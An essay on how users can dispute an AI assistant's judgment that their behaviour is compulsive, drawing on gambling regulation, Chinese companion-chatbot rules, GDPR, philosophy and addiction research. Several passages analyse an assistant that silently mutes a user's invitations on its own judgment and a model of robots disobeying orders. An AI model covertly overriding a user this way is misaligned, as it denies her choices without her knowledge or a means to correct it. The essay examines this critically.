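# Letting users contest an AI's classification of their behaviour as compulsive

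## What the system decides and what a user can dispute

Many AI systems infer what a person wants from what the person does, treating each choice as evidence of a preference. A video service tracks what its users watch, a shop tracks what they buy, and a personal assistant with access to a calendar, browser and phone can track much more. This inference is less reliable for compulsive behaviour, which here means behaviour that a person finds hard to stop and keeps repeating although it conflicts with what they want on reflection. A designer may therefore have the system judge which behaviour is compulsive and treat it differently. That judgment is a compulsion classification, whether the system states it or only acts on it. Discounting a choice means giving it less weight, or none, as evidence of what the person wants because the system has classified it as compulsive.

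Dana, an invented user, plays online chess past midnight four nights a week. Her AI assistant manages her notifications and evening schedule. It used to assume she liked chess because she played it often, as it still does with her running and podcasts. Lately it has begun to discount the late sessions as evidence of what she likes. It mutes invitations to play and suggests bed at about half past eleven.

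Dana may be glad of this, or she may think the assistant has misjudged her. In that case, much depends on what contestation the assistant allows. Contestation is any formal way for a person to dispute a system's judgment about them. An override lets Dana change the outcome immediately, without review. An appeal has someone else re-examine the judgment and decide. Profile editing lets her change her goal profile, a record of her aims and limits that she can read and the assistant works from.

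### Why a system would discount a choice

*So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) discusses inverse reinforcement learning, a family of techniques that infer people's goals from their behaviour. These techniques commonly assume that people choose what they think is best, apart from some random noise. The standard example of how this can go wrong is a smoker who is trying to quit and failing. The person smokes too regularly for the behaviour to be treated as noise, so the system infers that they want to smoke. The example comes from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016), which adds that a model can predict the smoker's behaviour very well and still fail to identify what the smoker values. Testing the model's predictions may therefore not reveal the error.

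*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform whose only goal is its users' welfare. The platform can still leave them worse off, because it treats what they consume as what they prefer. The paper gives the example of a party guest who has absent-mindedly eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A considerate host refills the bowl, but the guest may have been hoping that somebody would move the chips out of reach, rather than loving them.

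Discounting is meant to keep the system from assuming that people prefer whatever they choose most often. Evans and colleagues built a model that allows for temptation and gave it the record of a diner who chose a donut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. The model estimated a 0.59 probability that the diner prefers the café. That is not much better than even odds, and the modellers had specified in advance which weaknesses the diner might have, but it shows that a model can favour the less frequent choice. With discounting, Dana's four late nights would no longer count as four pieces of evidence that Dana prefers chess.

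The correction also rests on weak evidence. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, lists six readings of a user who stops scrolling and lets a video play for twelve seconds. The user may enjoy such videos, may have hated this one and watched it anyway, or may have looked up because a spouse was talking. Brown also cites the economist Amartya Sen's point that an observer who sees a smoker light up cannot tell whether the smoker is savouring a reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack. Similarly, behaviour alone cannot show whether Dana likes her midnight chess or regrets it. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against both ignoring the addictive pull of online content and assuming that all of it is addictive. The assistant's logs cannot rule out that Dana's chess is safe to keep offering, like salad that a host refills.

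The assistant is trying to serve Dana's endorsed preferences, the ones she stands by on reflection and doesn't merely act on. She is the obvious authority on them, but her answer may depend on when she is asked. Lyngs and colleagues describe a fictional meeting of technology executives who need a measure of what users really want. One proposes combining what people do with what they report, in the moment, that they most want to be doing. Another proposes minimising the regret people feel when they look back. These measures could give different results for Dana, who might rate her chess nine out of ten at one in the morning and three out of ten on Sunday afternoon. A third executive doubts that the later judgement should be decisive, since people may regret whichever life they happened to lead.

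### From a silent change to a block

A classification can affect Dana in four ways. The assistant may silently change its recommendations, dropping chess from her suggestions and hiding invitations. It may send a prompt she can dismiss, such as a suggestion to go to bed. It may set a limit, such as two games after midnight. Or it may block the chess site until morning.

A block is the most intrusive effect and the easiest to notice, while a silent change is the least intrusive and the hardest to notice, which also makes it the hardest to contest. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) analysed 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics and drew from them the steps that a challenge requires. A person must first know that a decision exists and that they can contest it. They then need enough explanation to judge whether a challenge is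 worth making, and a way to reach whoever will review it. Dana can tell that something has happened when a site refuses to open, but a muted invitation gives her no sign of it.

Dana will probably look for a reason for the quiet evening, and she may get it wrong. Brown draws on research into users' often mistaken theories about why a system shows them what it does. In one of his hypothetical cases, a progressive Muslim woman notices that her feed is full of content for conservative Muslims, infers that she must be behaving like one, and pulls back from her relatives. The feed was actually based on her neighbourhood. Dana may similarly decide that her chess friends no longer like her. If she then plays less, her logs will show a declining interest in chess that the muting caused. An assistant that learns from those logs will take them as evidence that its classification was correct, or at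 least harmless.

*Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a framework for governing AI systems with human-like manners, uses the term "stealth influence" for cases where a system exerts pressure under the guise of care or expertise and the user reaches a decision without perceiving it. The muting fits that description even if everyone who designed it meant well.

A prompt is better, but it discloses less than it seems to. "Time for bed?" reads like a courtesy the assistant extends to everyone. It does not tell Dana that the assistant has stopped counting her late games as evidence of what she enjoys, and dismissing the message does not change the classification. Visible and silent effects can also occur together, so Dana may successfully dispute the bedtime message without ever learning about the invitations.

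### The facts, the label, the authority and the response

Suppose Dana does find out. She might first dispute the facts by saying she played twice, not four times. Perhaps the assistant counted a browser tab she left open, or a week when her brother used her account. Records can usually settle this without Dana having to reveal anything about her inner life.

She might instead accept the count but dispute the label, saying that the games are a hobby. A log can't settle that, because the answer depends on whether the games conflict with what she wants on reflection and whether she finds it hard to stop. If she is right, the system has wrongly classified her as compulsive, which is a false positive.

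A user can also reasonably object that the system has no authority to judge, even when its judgment is correct. A neighbour may be right about someone's drinking and still have no business hiding the bottles. The assistant's authority depends on what Dana agreed to. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that AI systems should help people flourish, with their consent. It distinguishes consented guidance, in which users authorise a system to help bring their immediate actions into line with their higher-order goals, from technocratic imposition, in which somebody else defines or enforces those goals. If Dana once asked the assistant to help her sleep, it has some standing to mention how late it is. It is much less clear whether that request also covered her invitations.

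Last, she may object only to the response: "a reminder would do." This concedes nearly everything and asks whether the measure is in proportion.

A procedure designed for one of these complaints may not cover the others. The Australian consultation paper proposed that people be able to challenge the "use or output" of an algorithm. Lyons and colleagues report that many respondents thought this too narrow and wanted to add the way a system is deployed, its design, its training data and its decision rules. If an appeal re-examined only outputs, Dana could dispute the number of nights and perhaps whether chess is a hobby, but she could not argue that her hobbies are none of the assistant's concern.

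The label also affects how everything else Dana says is received. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher Peter Strawson describes this effect in how people regard each other. "He didn't know" excuses a single act without changing how we see the agent, whereas "That's purely compulsive behaviour on his part" invites us to see the agent himself differently. We move towards what Strawson calls the objective attitude, and begin to see the person as someone to manage, cure or train. He thought we could talk and even negotiate with someone we regard wholly in this way, but could not reason with them. A designer who decides how much Dana's objections should count once the assistant has classified her faces a similar choice. If they count for little, even her correction of the facts will look like an excuse.

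### Wanting to play and wanting to want it

The dispute over the response matters in its own right, not only as a fallback for a user who has lost the argument about the label, as an example from Frankfurt shows. *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971) distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or not have some desire. A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving in order to understand them, but has no wish to take the drug. When a person wants a particular desire to be the one that actually moves them, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. It is close to an endorsed preference, but an endorsed preference has to survive some reflection, while Frankfurt lets people form their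 volitions capriciously.

He then compares addicts who have the same physical condition and the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants the drug and he wants to refrain, and he wants the second desire to win; when it loses, he can say that the force that moved him was not his own. The willing addict is delighted with his condition, and if the craving began to fade he would take steps to renew it. Frankfurt holds that the willing addict's will is not free, because the craving would prevail whatever he thought of it, and that he nonetheless takes the drug freely, since it is also the desire he wants to act on. Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, puts the contrast neatly: both men lack control over what they do, and they differ in whether what they do expresses who they are. (There is a third addict, the wanton, who never considers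 which of his desires he would like to win. An assistant in search of his endorsed preferences would find none.)

An unwilling Dana closes her laptop at two in the morning, disgusted with herself. The assistant reads her correctly when it discounts those games, and she may be grateful for a good deal of interference. A willing Dana admits that she couldn't stop if she tried, and she once lost a bet that she could. But she loves the midnight games, and if they lost their pull she would look for stronger opponents. She can cheerfully agree that she is hooked and still want her invitations back without contradicting herself.

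This works only if "compulsive" means roughly what "hooked" means. On the stricter definition, which also requires a conflict with what she wants on reflection, the willing Dana is not compulsive and the assistant has produced a false positive. But a system working from behaviour would probably apply the looser label, because repetition and failed attempts to stop leave traces in a log, while a conflict in Dana's mind may not. The unwilling Dana could also object, because she may want to break the habit herself, with no help beyond a reminder.

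### When the objection may come from the compulsion

The main difficulty is that Dana has to dispute the classification using the same judgment it calls into question. Frankfurt himself allows that people deceive themselves about their second-order desires as readily as about their first-order ones. Suppose that at 12:40 a.m., with an opponent waiting, Dana tells the assistant that she has thought it over and wants to play. A willing Dana would mean it, but an unwilling Dana might say the same thing because of the pull of the game, and believe it until morning. If the assistant takes her at her word, the protection fails just when it was meant to work. If it discounts her objection along with the games, a user wrongly classified as compulsive can't correct the error, because each denial counts as another symptom. Psychiatrists face a version of this problem with insight, a person's awareness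 of their own disorder. Dana's refusal is no better evidence of what she wants than her agreement would be, and *Situating Vulnerability* warns that a user who has gradually handed over her judgment may be entirely satisfied with the arrangement, so her apparent consent doesn't show that the decision is hers.

There are four main ways to handle a dispute over the classification. The first is to let the user decide. Dana's override works at any hour, and everyone accepts that she will sometimes use it out of compulsion. The second is to let a reviewer with no stake in tonight's game decide. Review takes time, so there has to be an interim measure, the restriction that applies while her objection is pending. The third is to follow goals set in advance. On Sunday afternoon Dana adds a precommitment, a limit on her own later choices, to her goal profile. A cooling-off period, a fixed delay between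 asking for a change and its taking effect, keeps her from deleting it at twenty to one. The fourth is to change the product. The chess site stops offering one-tap rematches in the small hours, so nobody has to decide what Dana really wants.

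## Where people can already contest such a classification

Lawmakers have regulated some systems that resemble Dana's assistant, but have not written rules for assistants like it. British gambling companies must watch their customers' accounts for signs of harm, and Chinese providers of companion chatbots must respond to signs of dependence. Both must give users some way to object. In the Netherlands and Germany, other people can ask for a gambler to be excluded, and the gambler gets a hearing first. Broader laws on automated decisions also apply, though mostly to decisions with serious effects.

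### Online gambling in Great Britain

The closest precedent is provision 3.4.3, *Remote customer interaction*, of the code that Britain's Gambling Commission attaches to gambling licences. A company that breaches it risks a fine, prosecution or the loss of its licence. Suppose, for example, that Dana's late games are online poker for money.

A gambling company must monitor a customer's account from the day she opens it, using at least seven indicators: the amount she spends, her spending patterns, time spent gambling, gambling behaviour, contact she initiates, use of gambling management tools, and account indicators. Setting a deposit limit counts as using a management tool, and writing in to complain counts as initiating contact. The code does not specify how much weight to give either, so a company could treat both the limit and the complaint as signs of harm.

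Each company decides for itself which combinations of indicators count as "strong". The regulator, the Gambling Commission, defended this in *Remote customer interaction* (2022), its response to a public consultation. Prescribing an action for every combination would have meant writing one detailed set of algorithms for the whole industry, which the regulator thought disproportionate and likely to encourage box-ticking. As a result, Dana may count as a strong case at one poker site and an ordinary customer at another.

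Under requirement 11 of the provision, the company must have automated processes that act on strong indicators in good time. The Gambling Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2023) gives three examples of a first step: a block on further gambling, a block on deposits, or a deposit limit. If the decision is fully automated and affects Dana significantly, the company must tell her what it has decided and that she may contest it. If she does, it must carry out what the guidance calls a substantive manual review. The block may stay until a member of staff has considered the case and the company has decided on a final action, which may be another block.

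Dana can appeal, but as a precaution she cannot play during the review. Requirement 11 and its guidance set no deadline for the review, and the reviewer works for the company that made the decision.

The code and the guidance differ somewhat on when a person has to review a case. Under the code, the company "must manually review" the operation of its automated processes "in each individual customer's case". Under the guidance, a decision that nobody contests does not need a substantive review, though staff are still expected to give it some consideration before the final action. The two could be reconciled if every customer got a brief review and only those who object got a thorough one, but the code makes no such distinction. The code is also binding, whereas companies only have to take the guidance into account. The difference matters most to a customer who doesn't object, perhaps because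 she is ashamed or never opened the email. On a plain reading of the code, somebody reviews her case anyway, while a company following the guidance could give it only a cursory check.

The code and the guidance also differ in scope. The code lets customers contest "any automated decision which affects them", but the guidance limits the duty to tell them to decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. That narrower phrasing comes from data protection law. In its consultation response, the Gambling Commission attributes the manual review and the right to contest to data protection requirements on automated processing. So the regulator applied a general safeguard to a case where the objector's trustworthiness is in doubt, rather than basing the right on a judgement about how far to trust someone who may be gambling compulsively.

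Requirement 10 also applies to customers who show strong indicators. The company must stop marketing to them and prevent them from taking up new bonus offers, which is the gambling counterpart of muting Dana's invitations. Dana would hardly notice a missing offer. The company has to tell her only if the missing bonus affects her significantly, and a company could reasonably conclude that it does not.

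The provision also guards against missed cases more than false positives. Companies must check that they interact with at least as many customers as the published rates of problem gambling would predict, and the Gambling Commission calls it "manifestly a failure" to identify fewer. There is no maximum, so a company can flag many contented players without looking deficient on this measure, and it is largely up to those players to correct the error by objecting. The Commission's consultation drew 971 responses and a shorter survey drew 12,125, and customers raised similar concerns about privacy and freedom of choice. In the survey, people strongly favoured helping a customer to use limiting tools as the first step, while fewer supported a spending cap or preventing the customer from gambling.

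The code does not list the grounds on which Dana may object. She could presumably dispute the facts, and she could argue that a deposit limit would be enough without a block, since the staff member has to choose a final action. The label is harder to dispute, because the reviewer will probably apply the company's own definition of a strong indicator. Arguing that the company has no right to concern itself with her gambling would fail, because the licence requires it to.

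### Companion chatbots in China

China's measures on human-like AI services have been in force since 15 July 2026. They apply to services, such as virtual friends and partners, that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide sustained emotional interaction. Three of their articles are relevant to contesting a classification, and they treat different classifications quite differently.

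Under Article 18, a provider that finds a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction must remind the user, by a pop-up or something equally noticeable, that an AI is generating the content. It must also remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. In シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a complete Japanese translation by a Tokyo law firm, the two-hour reminder is in a separate sentence and covers every user. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *China issues rules to address emotional dependency on AI companion bots*, also list it apart from the pop-ups for dependence. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's summary, instead lists both reminders as duties towards dependent users.

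The distinction matters here because the two-hour reminder depends only on time, so a user who dislikes it cannot complain that it has misjudged her. The dependence pop-up does rest on a judgment. Article 18 requires the provider to remind the user that the companion is an AI, but does not require it to disclose that it has found her dependent. Since providers must also tell all users that they are dealing with an AI, she could easily take the pop-up for a routine notice and not realise that a judgment lies behind it, as with Dana's "Time for bed?"

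Article 14 requires providers to identify users who are minors, switch them to a restricted mode or take other prescribed measures, and offer a corresponding channel for appeal. The restricted mode includes time limits and regular reminders of reality, and it lets guardians receive alerts, block particular characters and cap spending. Minors may not have virtual partners or virtual relatives. An adult whom the system mistakes for a minor can face these restrictions, but can appeal against the finding about their age.

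A finding of dependence comes with no such appeal. However, Article 21 requires every provider to run a convenient and effective complaints channel, publish how it handles cases and how long it takes, and report the outcome. This channel covers users' appeals as well as complaints from the public. シティユーワ法律事務所 use the same word for a user's appeal in Articles 14 and 21, and Latham & Watkins also list appeals among the submissions that Article 21 covers. A user who thinks a provider has wrongly found her dependent can therefore probably use the channel. But the article does not require a human reviewer or a fresh look at the evidence, and it does not specify what happens to the pop-ups in the meantime.

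One plausible reason for the difference is that an identity card can settle someone's age, while nothing comparable can settle whether she is dependent. Another is that a pop-up affects the user much less than losing a virtual partner. However, other findings about a user's state of mind can have heavier consequences. Under Article 13, a provider that finds a user clearly threatening self-harm or facing serious financial loss must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Understandably, nobody would delay that call for an appeal, but if the call was a mistake, the user's only recourse afterwards is the general channel.

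The measures also leave the threshold undefined. Zhang Linghan, who heads an institute for AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, told a newspaper that this was the hardest part of putting them into practice. She sees no quantified standard for when an AI is inducing addiction or when a user's emotions call for human intervention (冯, 2026, *拟人化互动服务之变*). Without one, providers may intervene too early or too late, and it is hard for users to show that they fall below the threshold.

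Two other provisions may help users more than their drafters intended. Article 16 lets users copy and delete their chat histories. A user can use a copy to dispute the facts, though deleting the history might remove evidence in her favour as well as evidence against her. A provider must also submit a safety assessment, which covers how it handles appeals and complaints, before launching a service or on reaching a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones. Provincial regulators review these assessments every year, so an outsider examines the appeals process as a whole but does not reconsider individual cases. The fines are modest, at up to 100,000 yuan for a serious breach or a refusal to correct one, and up to 200,000 if the breach has harmed someone's life or health.

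Some Chinese lawyers want the measures to go further. 法治日报's *完善拟人化互动服务的权利保障方案* (2026), a commentary in a national legal newspaper, proposes separate, clearly labelled settings for the functions that most affect how attached a user becomes, so that users can adjust the depth of the interaction themselves. This is close to profile editing. According to the same commentary, users become less capable of careful judgment as dependence accumulates. If so, the users who most need the settings may be the least able to choose them well.

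Dana's assistant is probably outside the measures, because they exclude work assistants and similar tools that do not involve sustained emotional interaction. But according to Mondaq's *当AI成为“陪伴者”*, a legal guide to the measures, a product called a work assistant may still fall under them if it remembers an employee's moods from one session to the next, keeps up a relationship and expresses feelings. An assistant that only moves Dana's meetings and mutes her notifications does none of this, but one that asks at midnight how she is coping and remembers the answer may be close to being covered.

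### Exclusion at someone else's request

In the British and Chinese cases, the company that provides the service also makes the judgment. Dutch and German gambling law also lets a wife, a brother or an employer start the process.

The Dutch register, Cruks, bars people from licensed online gambling, casinos and slot machine arcades. It is mainly for people who register themselves, but relatives and others close to a gambler can also ask the gambling authority to register them, as can a gambling company that suspects harm. The authority must examine the grounds and hear the gambler's side before it decides. An involuntary exclusion lasts six months. The gambler can object to the authority and then go to an administrative court, but under the general rules of Dutch administrative law, an objection does not suspend the decision.

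Germany's system, OASIS, uses a central file that gambling companies must check before they let someone play. The 2021 Interstate Treaty on Gambling requires companies to exclude a player if staff observations, reports from third parties or other facts give them reason to believe that the player is at risk of addiction, over-indebted or staking more than they can afford. The player must have a chance to respond before the exclusion goes into the file. These exclusions normally last at least a year. They end only if the player applies, and then only after a one-month cooling-off period.

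The Dutch and German systems provide a hearing before the exclusion, while the British rule provides one after the block. The difference probably reflects how fast the harm can happen. A family that has watched someone gamble for two years can wait some weeks for a decision, but a delay could be too late for a customer who is emptying a bank account tonight. Once a Dutch or German exclusion is in force, it continues while the person disputes it, and a British block may too. None of the three systems lifts the restriction immediately on the person's word alone.

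For Dana, who may complain matters as much as the hearing. Her partner, tired of the screen, might tell the assistant that her chess has got out of hand. Under the Dutch model, somebody would test that claim and ask Dana about it. If the assistant simply counted it as evidence without telling her, her partner would have the influence of a third-party applicant, but Dana would get no hearing.

### General law on automated decisions

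The right that the British regulator borrowed comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law. The article forbids decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, authorised by law, or based on their explicit consent. If the company relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

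A compulsion classification may only be a score that another part of the system acts on, so it is not obviously a decision. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar problem in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had calculated the probability that a loan applicant would repay, and a lender had refused the loan. If only the refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not have used Article 22 against SCHUFA, and the lender might know little about how SCHUFA had produced the score. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it.

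Suppose Dana's assistant passes a "compulsive" flag to the chess site, and the site locks her out whenever it receives the flag. Under the court's reasoning, the flag itself could count as the decision, and Dana could take her objection to the assistant's maker, who can correct the flag, rather than to the chess site. But SCHUFA's score had led a lender to refuse someone a loan. Dana would still have to show that losing her midnight chess affects her in a similarly significant way, and many lawyers would doubt that it does.

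A stricter rule may apply if the flag counts as health data. Article 22 permits solely automated decisions based on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and in either case with suitable safeguards. A guess from chess logs is quite different from a medical record, but "compulsive" sounds somewhat like a diagnosis. A company might therefore prefer to record a "late-night usage pattern", which would change its legal position more than it would change the effect on Dana.

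The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the United Kingdom's version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which drop the general prohibition but keep tighter limits for sensitive data such as health data. When a company makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement, it must still inform the person, let them make representations and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention on request. A British gambler therefore has less protection from automated decisions but much the same remedy after one is made.

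Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people who face a significant decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, if they consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask whoever used the system to explain its role and the main elements of the decision, but the article does not give them a right to a review. Its original start date was 2 August 2026, but lawmakers have since moved the duties for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is not one of those duties, but it depends on the same category of system, so it may have little practical effect before then. It does not help Dana in either case, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and policing, but not a personal assistant that manages someone's evenings.

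### What chat assistants offer

The companies behind the best-known chat assistants have done more to let users dispute judgments about their age than judgments about their habits. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would suggest breaks during long sessions. Its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes how an adult misclassified as a minor can restore full access by confirming their age with a selfie. Neither document describes a way to dispute a judgment that one's use has become unhealthy. Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, also based its protections on age. According to Mondaq, it withdrew open-ended chat from users under eighteen and introduced new age checks.

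Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (2026) accepts a user's reliance on Claude if the user would endorse it on reflection, but it does not give users a procedure for correcting Claude when it misjudges this. A user can reply that she is fine, but if Claude does not accept her answer, she has nobody else to turn to within that conversation.

### Dana's evening under these rules

A block until morning is the effect that fits these rules best. If Dana were playing poker, the British company would have to tell her about an automated block and let her contest it, because the guidance gives "disrupting customer choice" as an example of a significant effect. But the block would probably lift before anyone read her objection. Realistically, she could get the classification changed so that the site stays open the next night.

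A limit of two games after midnight resembles the deposit limit, which the guidance names alongside the block. It is a weaker case under the GDPR than a block, since Dana can still play. Only the Chinese measures regulate anything like the bedtime prompt, and under them Dana would have only the general channel of Article 21. She could also dismiss the message, which is easier than any appeal but leaves the classification unchanged.

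The law gives Dana the least protection when the assistant makes a change without telling her. Requirement 10 even obliges gambling companies to make a change of this kind, and a customer may never find out. Each muted invitation is trivial by itself, so a legal test that looks for significant effects is unlikely to cover it. Over six months Dana might lose a circle of friends because of the muting, which most people would call significant, but the assistant would never have made a single decision of that size for her to contest.

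## The view that the user's own word should decide

Most laws that let people object to a classification leave the decision with somebody else, whereas an immediate override would let Dana decide. If she told the assistant "I want to play tonight", it would restore her invitations and stop suggesting that she go to bed. It might still estimate that her late games are compulsive, but it could not act on that estimate after she objected.

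Most of the writers whose arguments best support this view were not thinking about software. They disagree about a good deal, but each gives a reason to doubt that anyone else would choose better for Dana.

### Who is entitled to judge

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that her own good is not a sufficient reason. Others may advise and urge her, even when she doesn't want to hear it, but she is the final judge. His reasons were partly practical. He thought that she cares more about her own well-being than anyone else does and knows far more about her feelings and circumstances. He also thought that when the public interferes in purely personal conduct, it will probably do so wrongly and in the wrong place. He accepted that people left alone would make mistakes, but considered this a smaller evil than letting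 others constrain them for their own good.

Mill could therefore accept the bedtime message, even a nagging one. Muting the invitations is harder to defend, because it keeps something from Dana rather than persuading her.

Mill allowed exceptions. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may seize him, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, the passer-by should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to reflect properly. Someone in the middle of a close game late at night is absorbed, but if ordinary absorption were enough, the exception would also cover people reading novels or watching football.

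A designer might reply that the assistant isn't imposing anybody else's idea of the good, because it serves Dana's own preferences with the errors removed. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticise this idea in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). Behavioural economists often treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them. The three critics argue that this treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives us no reason to believe in such an agent. For example, a man might take cake when the cafeteria puts cake at the front, and fruit when it puts fruit there. Even with unlimited attention and flawless reasoning, he might find whatever is in front of him more appealing. There may then be no true preference for an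 outsider to recover.

In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden proposes instead to give people more opportunity to get whatever they turn out to want, even if their wants change from day to day. A responsible person, in his sense, treats her past and future choices as her own, including those she would not make today. On this view, Dana's enthusiasm at one in the morning and her regret on Sunday are both hers, and the assistant should not promote one over the other.

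This is a good argument against an assistant that infers from Dana's logs that she has a hidden, better self. It is weaker against an assistant that relies on something she has said. If she announced on Sunday that she wants to stop, she stated that preference herself, and no outsider had to infer it.

### Addiction as strong desire and as foresight

In *A Liberal Account of Addiction* (2010), Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu dispute the assumption that addiction reduces self-control. They regard addictive desires as strong appetites for pleasure that differ from other appetites only in strength. They argue that disapproval of drugs and pleasure-seeking has biased how people interpret the evidence, and conclude that we should presume addicted people to be autonomous until further evidence shows otherwise. They had already applied this view in defending the ability of people addicted to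 heroin to consent to treatment in which doctors prescribe it.

Foddy and Savulescu's presumption can be rebutted, so it allows that some addicted people may not be content. Their argument puts the burden of proof on the assistant, and four late nights a week would not be enough evidence to meet it.

The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy showed how a person could even choose a harmful habit with foresight. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), a person's utility at any moment is u(c, S, y), where c is how much of the habit-forming good she consumes, y is everything else she consumes, and S is a stock built up by past consumption. In its simplest form, the stock changes at the rate

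dS/dt = c − δS,

so it grows as she consumes and fades at the rate δ. In a harmful addiction, a larger stock makes her worse off (∂u/∂S < 0) but makes the next unit more rewarding (∂²u/∂c∂S > 0). She knows all this and chooses the path that gives her the most discounted utility over her lifetime. She counts as addicted if consuming more now leads her to consume more later, even after she has allowed for the future harm. For Dana, S might be the months of late games that have made other evenings seem dull.

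Such a person can be unhappy and truthfully say that she wants to quit. Becker and Murphy compare smokers who say they want to stop but can't with single people who say the same about marrying. They suggest that both groups will act when the long-term benefits of changing sufficiently exceed the short-term drawbacks.

Some evidence supports the model. Becker, Michael Grossman and Murphy (1994) studied cigarette sales across American states and estimated that a permanent price rise of 10 per cent cuts smoking by 4 per cent in the short run and 7.5 per cent in the long run. The larger long-run effect fits a habit that weakens gradually. However, Christopher Auld and Paul Grootendorst (2004) applied the standard statistical test to other goods and found that milk, eggs and oranges also appeared rationally addictive. The economists Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi raised a more serious difficulty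 in 2001. They found that smokers cut back after a tax rise was announced but before it took effect, which suggests foresight. But they also showed that people who look ahead and still struggle with self-control would behave in much the same way, so Dana could foresee her bad mornings and still be the unwilling addict.

### What a small reward can change

Trials of contingency management, which rewards people for drug-free urine samples, show that modest rewards for abstaining make a considerable difference. They would make none if cravings were truly irresistible. In 1994 Stephen Higgins and colleagues randomly assigned 40 cocaine-dependent adults to counselling with or without vouchers. For twelve weeks the vouchers grew in value with each consecutive clean sample and dropped back to the starting value after a positive one. Over 24 weeks, 75 per cent of the voucher group completed treatment,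 against 40 per cent of the others. The voucher group's longest unbroken abstinence averaged 11.7 weeks, against 6.0 for the others. Nancy Petry and colleagues (2005) ran a larger trial with 415 stimulant users at eight community clinics, using prize draws instead of vouchers. In the prize group, 49 per cent stayed in treatment for the full twelve weeks, against 35 per cent of those who received only the usual care.

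Carl Hart, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, recruited habitual crack smokers to stay on a hospital ward. Each day they smoked a sample dose while blindfolded, and several times afterwards they could choose between the same dose again and $5 in cash or a voucher. They would receive the reward only when the study ended weeks later. They usually chose the drug when the dose was large, but often took the reward when the dose was small. Hart ran similar experiments with methamphetamine users. John Tierney reported in the *New York Times* in 2013 that every participant took the money when Hart raised the reward to $20.

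These results count against the view that the drug simply controls a person, and so against treating Dana's "yes" as a reflex. But they don't show that people endorsed their own drug use. A man who chooses $20 over a small dose on a quiet ward may still hate his habit, and may find the drug harder to refuse at home with a dealer downstairs. Hart's groups were small. The patients in the voucher trials had sought treatment, and many used cocaine again despite the payments. The benefit also shrinks when the payments stop. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Meredith Ginley and colleagues found that the odds of abstinence up to a year later were only about a fifth higher than with other treatments.

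The trials can also support the other side. If a small, well-timed reward helps people do what they came to the clinic to do, a small, well-timed obstacle might help Dana too.

### When a machine should follow orders

All these arguments question whether an outsider can know better than the person. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) worked out mathematically what follows if an outsider can. In their model, a person orders an action in each round, and a robot, which can be any autonomous system, either carries out the order or does something else. The value of an action a to her is a weighted sum of its features, θᵀφ(a), and she knows the weights θ but the robot does not. She sometimes makes mistakes. The probability that she orders a given action is proportional to exp(value/β), so she orders better actions more often, and a larger β means more errors.

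The robot's autonomy advantage, Δ, is the value it is expected to gain by acting on its own estimate instead of her order:

Δ = E[value of the robot's action − value of the ordered action].

Δ measures how much better a robot serves a person, on average, than one that always obeys her. Milli and colleagues proved that Δ is never negative for a robot that has a correct model of the person and acts on its average estimate of her weights. Obeying every order is best only if she never errs. If she does err, the robot can still learn what she values from many orders together, because random mistakes tend to cancel out. The more error-prone she is, the more the robot can eventually gain, though it learns more slowly. In the long run it follows only the orders that are best for her.

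The strength of this case against an override depends on the robot's model of what the person cares about. When the researchers removed features that mattered to the person, the robot disobeyed more than it should have, and Δ could fall below zero, meaning the person would have been better off with a purely obedient robot. Suppose a late game loses Dana 2 points through lost sleep and gains her 3 from the company of an old friend who lives abroad, so her order to let her play is worth +1. An assistant that tracks her sleep but not her friendships counts only the −2, treats the order as a mistake and mutes the friend. Adding irrelevant features did much less damage in the simulations. The robot became more obedient and still did better than a purely obedient one.

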